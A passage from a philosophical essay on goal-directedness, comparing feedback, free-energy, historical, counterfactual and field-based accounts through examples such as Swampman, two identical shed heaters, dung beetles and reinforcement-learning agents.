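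With hunger, too, an error can exist without determining what a person does. Matthen describes a man who has had only coffee since seven and is hungry by one o'clock. If he is absorbed in a difficult paper, he may not notice his hunger and won't eat. If he is due at a doctoral examination, he will notice it but put lunch off. Matthen concludes that hunger ordinarily makes people eat by giving them a reason, which other reasons can outweigh.

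Feedback alone, then, seems to explain neither the woman on the coach nor the rat that stops pressing for spoiled food. Both need some record of what an action leads to, and the woman also needs a way to compare outcomes she isn't sensing. None of this requires causes that lie in the future, and ordinary machinery could do all of it. Calling the whole arrangement feedback is harmless as long as the word now covers set points, models and comparisons between imagined results, but anyone who uses it that way has given up the claim that wanting is nothing more than what a thermostat does.

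### Grading systems by how far ahead they look

Some theorists prefer to use one framework for all systems and distinguish them by degree. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use the free energy principle, according to which a system that maintains its own existence behaves as if it were minimising its surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability under the system's model of how its sensations arise. Free energy is never less than surprise and is easier to calculate, so lowering it keeps surprise down.

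For a single quantity, this amounts to feedback under another name. Suppose an animal's model expects a body temperature of 37 degrees, with a bell-shaped spread whose standard deviation is half a degree. The extra surprise at temperature T is then

```
extra surprise = (T − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²)
```

which comes to 2 at 36 degrees and 8 at 35. The slope of this curve is proportional to T − 37. An animal that warmed or cooled itself in proportion to the slope would therefore respond exactly like the proportional heater, with a set point of 37.

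Beni and Friston distinguish systems that reduce free energy only from moment to moment, among which they include the weather and evolution, from systems whose models have what they call temporal depth. These models cover what would follow from actions the system has not taken, so the system can choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. Its goals are states that it intends to reach but may never reach, so a person can have goals and the weather cannot. Beni and Friston present this as a step beyond accounts based on negative feedback, though in the same tradition.

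This kind of scale fits the evidence better than a single line between feedback and foresight. The cat chasing a mouse would score low on it, and the woman on the coach would score higher. The scale also accounts for the case of the lost keys, because a model can represent a state of the world that never comes about.

It is harder to tell how deep a given system's model is. The mouse drinks before sleeping because a clock excites some of its neurons, though its behaviour alone suggests that it is looking hours ahead. Changing the circumstances should distinguish looking ahead from responding to a clock. If somebody tells the woman that the coach has a toilet after all, she will drink. The mouse would presumably still drink at the usual hour even if an experimenter were about to keep it awake with plenty of water, though it might not if it had learned the experimenter's routine. Like the devaluation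 experiments, this tests the model that the animal uses rather than one that a theorist has written down for it.

A deeper model doesn't determine what to prefer, either. The animal's model "expects" 37 degrees in the sense that the animal works to keep that temperature, and the calculation of surprise started from that figure. The woman's calculation likewise started from her preference for a dry mouth over a full bladder. Looking further ahead changes which action serves these preferences, but something else has to explain why she has them.

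## Whether a goal depends on history, present organisation or where the boundary is drawn

Even if we knew why the woman on the coach prefers a dry mouth to a full bladder, we could still ask whether the origin of that preference has any bearing on whether it is hers. To investigate this, we can imagine systems that are identical now but have different pasts.

### Two identical controllers

Suppose an engineer installs a thermostat and a heater in a garden shed, where they keep the temperature near 18 degrees. In another shed, a storm throws scrap together and, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, forms exactly the same device. Both heaters run more when it snows. Nobody could tell by examining the devices which one had a maker.

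Anyone who identifies goals by present behaviour must say that the two devices have the same goal. Tugby notes that, on such theories, even a system that came together by accident can be goal-directed.

A critic who thinks that every device gets its goal from what somebody wants must say that the storm's heater has no goal, since nobody wanted anything from it. Someone who ties purposes to self-maintenance will say that neither device has a purpose of its own, because neither repairs itself.

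Historical theories separate the devices by how they came to be there. Larry Wright proposed in 1973, in a definition that Tugby quotes, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. The engineer's heater is in its shed because it keeps the shed warm, while the other is there because of a storm. But if a gardener discovers the scrap, notices that her seedlings survive the frost beside it, and leaves it in place for that reason, then it too is there because it keeps the shed warm. It has acquired a function without a designer or any change in its parts.

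Wright's definition is too broad as it stands. Patrick Butlin (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022) repeats Christopher Boorse's objection about a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but nobody would say that the leak is for poisoning people. Historical theorists therefore usually count only certain histories, above all natural selection and learning.

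### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to carry on with his work. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise the friends, since he had never met them, or mean anything by his words.

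This is convincing about memory. Swampman may have a vivid impression of Davidson's wedding, but he can't be remembering it, because he wasn't there. It is less convincing about thirst. After the walk from the swamp, his blood is too concentrated, so he pours a glass of water and drinks it. The main positions imply the following descriptions of this drink and of the two heaters.

| What gives a thing a goal | Engineer's heater | Storm's heater | Swampman's first drink |
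|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback now | Keeping the shed warm | Keeping the shed warm | Restoring his blood |
| Somebody's wants | The engineer's goal | None until somebody uses it | None, unless he has wants that nobody gave him |
| Selection or learning | A function, from the engineer's choice | None at first | None at first |
| Self-maintenance | None of its own | None of its own | Keeping himself alive |

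Some historical theorists accept the verdict in the table. Millikan wrote in 1984 that an accidental double of a person might be conscious as that person is, but would have no beliefs or intentions. Butlin, who thinks that agents need a history of learning, says that Swampman would not be an agent straight away. This view is consistent, but it has an awkward result. Once water has relieved his thirst a few times, Swampman has begun to acquire the right sort of history. He could then have a goal in reaching for his tenth glass that he lacked in reaching for his first, although he reached for both in the same way and, as far as he could tell, for the same reason.

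Another reply, from the philosopher David Papineau, is that a theory of this kind describes what goals are in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water is. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O, but this doesn't refute the chemists. The reply is partly fair, since Swampman is imaginary. But we accept that water is H₂O because its composition explains how it behaves now. A person's ancestry explains how she came to have the mechanisms of thirst, but we can explain how they work without referring to her ancestry.

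Historical theories also face problems that don't depend on imagined cases like Swampman. Tugby describes sea turtles, which dig nests with their flippers. Even if flippers evolved only because they helped ancestral turtles swim, digging is surely now one of their functions. A historical theorist can answer that turtles that dug badly have left fewer young since then, so recent selection gives flippers this function. That seems right, but it means that the first turtles to dig with their flippers, like Swampman, lacked the selection history that the function requires. Fish that live in complete darkness pose the opposite problem, because their ancestry gives their eyes the function of seeing, which the eyes no longer perform.

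### What counts as broken

Despite these drawbacks, a history provides a standard for judging whether something has malfunctioned. If both heaters start chilling their sheds, a historical theorist can say that the engineer's heater has broken, but that the storm's heater, if the gardener hasn't found it yet, has only changed.

Theories based on present organisation need a standard for malfunction that doesn't come from history. As Tugby explains, Boorse holds that a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to, and malfunctions when it can't do what parts of its type typically do. Neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is malfunctioning, because hearts typically pump blood.

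Boorse judges normal function over a long period, to meet the objection that if an epidemic stopped most hearts from pumping properly, those hearts would still be defective. If the whole Earth went dark for two days, nobody could see, but seeing would still be a normal function of the human eye. One commentator puts the period at between about two lifetimes and a thousand years. So although Boorse doesn't make history part of what a function is, he needs it to say when something has gone wrong.

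His method doesn't work for the storm's heater, because it is the only one of its kind and has no past. It might work for Swampman if we class him with people because he resembles them. Suppose the lightning had given him a leaking heart valve that Davidson never had. A doctor would want to mend it because the heart delivers less blood than the rest of his body needs, and a self-maintenance theorist can give that reason without using statistics. This is probably the best account of malfunction that a present-organisation theorist can give, but it covers only things that maintain themselves. Whether a thermostat is faulty still depends on what its makers or users want from it.

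### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more recent test, based on what a system would do if the world changed rather than on what the system is like. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy (the rule connecting what it senses with what it does) when its actions came to have different effects. A rock of exactly the right size may block a pipe as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

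In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. Because the ice is slippery, the mouse goes the way it intends three times in four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30 percent. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities would swap. A mouse that was trying to get cheese would then start heading left, provided it could find out about the change, for example through repeated trials on the new ice.

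Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that its heater now cools the room. The finished thermostat fails because, although it varies the heat from hour to hour, it keeps the same policy of turning on the heater when the room is too cold, which now makes the room colder. But if the designers had known how the heater worked, they would probably have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat passes when it is considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

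This is close to what Jonas thought about the torpedo, but for a different reason. The definition requires the creating process to be sensitive to what the device's actions will do, but not to want anything.

Both shed heaters fail this test on their own. The engineer's heater passes if we include the engineer, but the storm's heater still fails if we include the storm, because the storm would have thrown the scrap together in the same way whatever the heater did. Swampman passes on his own. If the taps in Davidson's house were the wrong way round, he would soon learn to turn the one marked "hot" for cold water. The test therefore counts Swampman as an agent as soon as he exists, without also counting a thermostat as one.

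### Which level adapts

The same test can help compare the systems that people have used to end the regress of designers. For each system, we reverse the effect of an action and ask what adapts. This comparison extends the idea in *Discovering Agents* but is not a result from that paper.

| System | What changes | What adapts | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater chills the room | The engineer, who rewires it | When she notices |
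| Homeostat | One magnet pushes another the opposite way | The homeostat's switches | After a few steps |
| Rat | Pressing a lever takes food away | The rat | Over repeated trials |
| Newly hatched sea turtle | The brightest light is inland | The turtle population, if anything | Over many generations |
| Engineer | The "warmer" button cools the room | The engineer | After one try, or when somebody tells her |

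Most of these systems pass the test for some actions and fail it for others. Ashby would still have to fix the homeostat if someone connected its relay backwards.

Animals that learn have similar limits. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food cup that moved in the same direction as they did but twice as far. They could reach it only by running away from it, but they kept chasing it. Chicks can learn a great deal about food, but apparently they can't easily learn to reach it by moving away.

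Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is over the sea. Where there are lamps behind the beach, many hatchlings crawl inland and die, so few get a second chance to learn. The population can adapt only if hatchlings inherit differences in how they respond to light. If the average response closed 2 percent of the remaining gap in each generation, as the average body temperature did in the earlier model, half the change would take 34 generations, or about a thousand years at thirty years per generation.

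The engineer adapts fastest because she doesn't need to fail first. But she too has policies she can't revise. If an illness made warmth dangerous to her, she could turn the heating down, but she would still shiver.

So the test helps show how a behaviour came to fit its environment, but it is much less useful for deciding whose goal the behaviour serves. Although only the turtle population adapts, the individual hatchling will die if it goes the wrong way. A self-maintenance theorist would say that reaching the sea is good for the hatchling even if it could never learn another route there.

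### Goals from training

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to machines trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the machine's policy changes if its actions start to have different effects. After training, engineers often freeze the policy. Kenton and colleagues hold that the training process is an agent, but that in general the frozen policy isn't.

Freezing does not always have this result. A language model whose stored numbers no longer change may still act differently if a user tells it that two buttons do the opposite of what their labels suggest, in which case it would pass for that action.

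Butlin disagrees, holding that a machine that has stopped learning can still be an agent, because agency depends on whether the right kind of learning produced its present outputs. He also distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A heart has a function but isn't an agent. Likewise, training can give part of a machine a function, if the part persists because of its effects, without giving the machine a goal.

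His example of a machine with functions and no goals is AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it received an image, assigned probabilities to the categories, and then received the correct label, which was used to make small changes to its connections. Its answer about one image didn't affect which image came next, so it couldn't learn to give an answer now for the sake of something later.

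A machine that learned to play Atari video games was different, because its moves affected what it would see next. It kept an estimate of how many points each move would eventually lead to, and corrected the estimate by an amount that depended on

```
points now + discount × (value of best next move) − (present estimate)
```

Suppose a game gives 10 points for opening a door, and the player first needs a key, which earns nothing. The machine's estimates all start at zero, the discount is 0.9, and the machine corrects each estimate in full. When it first opens the door, its estimate for that move rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, its estimate for that move rises to 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. The machine will now pick up the key because of what that leads to. Butlin thinks this sensitivity to later results is what gives a whole system a goal.

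This is a weaker sense of "goal" than the one psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed action from habit. Butlin says he isn't trying to capture their distinction, and the game-playing machine's behaviour would probably count as habit by their standards. This weaker sense also leaves open where the machine's goals come from. No programmer needed to think of the key, but somebody decided that the machine should get as many points as possible. As with the homeostat, trial and error explains how the machine pursues a standard of success but not why it has that standard.

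Under a history requirement, a case like that of the identical controllers also arises for machines that learn. An engineer could record what the game player does in every situation and train another machine to copy it by giving it the correct move each time, as AlexNet was given correct labels. The two machines would then play identically. Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because the copy learned its moves without any sensitivity to their consequences. For the same reason, he denied in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents. Developers now commonly train such models further by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which seems to meet his conditions.

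### Choosing a frame

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as part of an agent if we include its designers in the system, and as no agent if we leave them out. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether any system is an agent depends on choices like this. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each of these conditions requires a prior choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame.

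The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary, since we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as a change, because its behaviour can vary between situations while the rule that produces it stays fixed.

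Goals are the most important case. An observer can describe any system as pursuing some goal, even a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour maximises a score that is always zero. We therefore need a further principle to pick out the goals worth mentioning, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. They leave open how we should choose a frame, though they mention Dennett's suggestion of treating something as an agent when that is useful.

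If they are right, it is hard to see how having a purpose differs from serving one. In one frame the torpedo has the goal of reaching the ship, and in another it only carries out the commander's goal. A third frame might treat the commander as an instrument of the navy. Jonas would have said that the commander has purposes in a way the torpedo doesn't, however anyone describes them. Tugby reports a similar complaint about theories on which a part's function depends on an investigator's interests. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter objected that biological structures would have had the same functions even if nobody had been there to take an interest.

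Abel and colleagues could reply that something can be relative to a frame and still be real. A passenger walking along a moving train has one definite speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. But some facts are the same in every frame, such as that she bumped into the door. Comparable facts about agents, if there are any, might rescue Jonas's distinction. One seems to be that a fox will die without food, since this is true wherever we draw the boundary between the fox and her surroundings, and no choice of frame will make a thermostat need warmth.

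Abel and colleagues' argument about goals also applies mainly to people who can only watch. As they acknowledge, behaviour observed without intervention does not determine the reward. An experimenter who can intervene will find that many descriptions of goals fail. For example, a rock said to have the "goal" of reaching the bottom of a hill will stop behind the first wall it meets and stay there.

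### Guidance from outside

In *An externalist teleology* (2021), the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea hold that everything with a goal is guided from outside its own boundary, as an artefact is. The guide is a field, by which they mean a larger structure that surrounds the thing and steers it, and it need not be a person. They therefore reject Aristotle's division between natural things, which have their goals inside them, and artefacts, which get theirs from a craftsman outside. Kant and Jonas kept some version of this division.

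Babcock and McShea's favourite example is the dung beetle, which rolls a ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. To avoid going round in a circle, the beetle keeps a straight course by the light of the sky. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the Milky Way, and the beetles lost their way. Nothing inside a beetle carries information about which way it is facing, so a stored list of leg movements would be useless as soon as the beetle stumbled.

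Even if everything with a goal gets its guidance from something larger, the regress of designers does not start again outwards, because the Milky Way can guide a beetle without having a goal or being guided itself. The fields may form a nested series, but it is a series of causes, like the hens and eggs, rather than of commands. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, say explicitly that their theory needs no deity with intentions at the outermost level.

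The theory avoids the regress partly because it leaves the beetle's goal unexplained. Every insect nearby is under the same sky, and a beetle with its nerves crossed could use the light to walk straight back to the pile. The light explains how the beetle keeps to its course, but the explanation for why that course leads away from the dung lies in the beetle, and probably in its ancestors. Babcock and McShea accept that internal mechanisms are necessary, and that knowing the field isn't enough to predict whether something will behave in a goal-directed way. Likewise, the air around the thermostat in the shed doesn't determine that 18 degrees is the right temperature.

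Babcock and McShea also have to explain how anybody can have a goal of her own. Suppose a current carries one swimmer out to sea although she is swimming hard for the shore, while another swims out to get away from some noisy children. On their theory, both are goal-directed, because something steers each of them away from the beach. But only the second swimmer is directing herself, because her wish for quiet is mainly what steers her. Babcock and McShea think of this wish as a large pattern of activity in her brain that surrounds and guides the smaller centres controlling her muscles. They therefore say that guidance from inside the organism's boundary adds to its agency, while guidance from outside reduces it.

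This keeps a difference between having a purpose and being moved, but it has some odd consequences. A bacterium swimming up a trail of food has less agency than one wandering aimlessly where there is none, and a hurricane has a little agency once it has formed an eye. Babcock and McShea accept both results, and add that more agency isn't always better. They also admit that the boundary can be hard to find. An ant may be better described as part of a colony that acts than as an agent itself. The swimmer's wish for quiet now has the role that a set point had in Powers's theory, so we can ask why she has it.

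### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that can be investigated. We can disturb a device to find out what it holds steady, and reverse the effects of its actions to find out whether it adapts. We can see whether an organism rebuilds a damaged part. Breeding records, fossils and workshop drawings are evidence of how things came to be as they are. The claim that a hatchling could learn to ignore the lamps, or that a certain organ evolved for digging, may be false.

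The example gives us every relevant fact about the storm's heater. It holds the shed near 18 degrees, can't rewire or repair itself, and came together by chance. People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether the heater has a goal, and examining it further won't help them because they are choosing between concepts of a goal. McShea and Babcock warn that familiar either-or divisions in discussions of teleology can hide undefended assumptions and a dependence on point of view, and demanding a yes or no about this heater seems to do the same.

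Whether Swampman feels thirsty, by contrast, does not seem to depend on how we choose to use a word, even if we cannot check. If Searle is right that purposes depend on consciousness, then a disagreement about whether Swampman has purposes could be about a fact.

Even where the choice is between concepts, some suit a given job better than others. Suppose a torpedo sinks a hospital ship. To find out whether it would have followed the ship through a turn, investigators need to examine its sensor and steering, but they don't need to know who built it. To find out whether it malfunctioned, they also need its specifications. To find out who meant to sink the ship, they have to question the commander.
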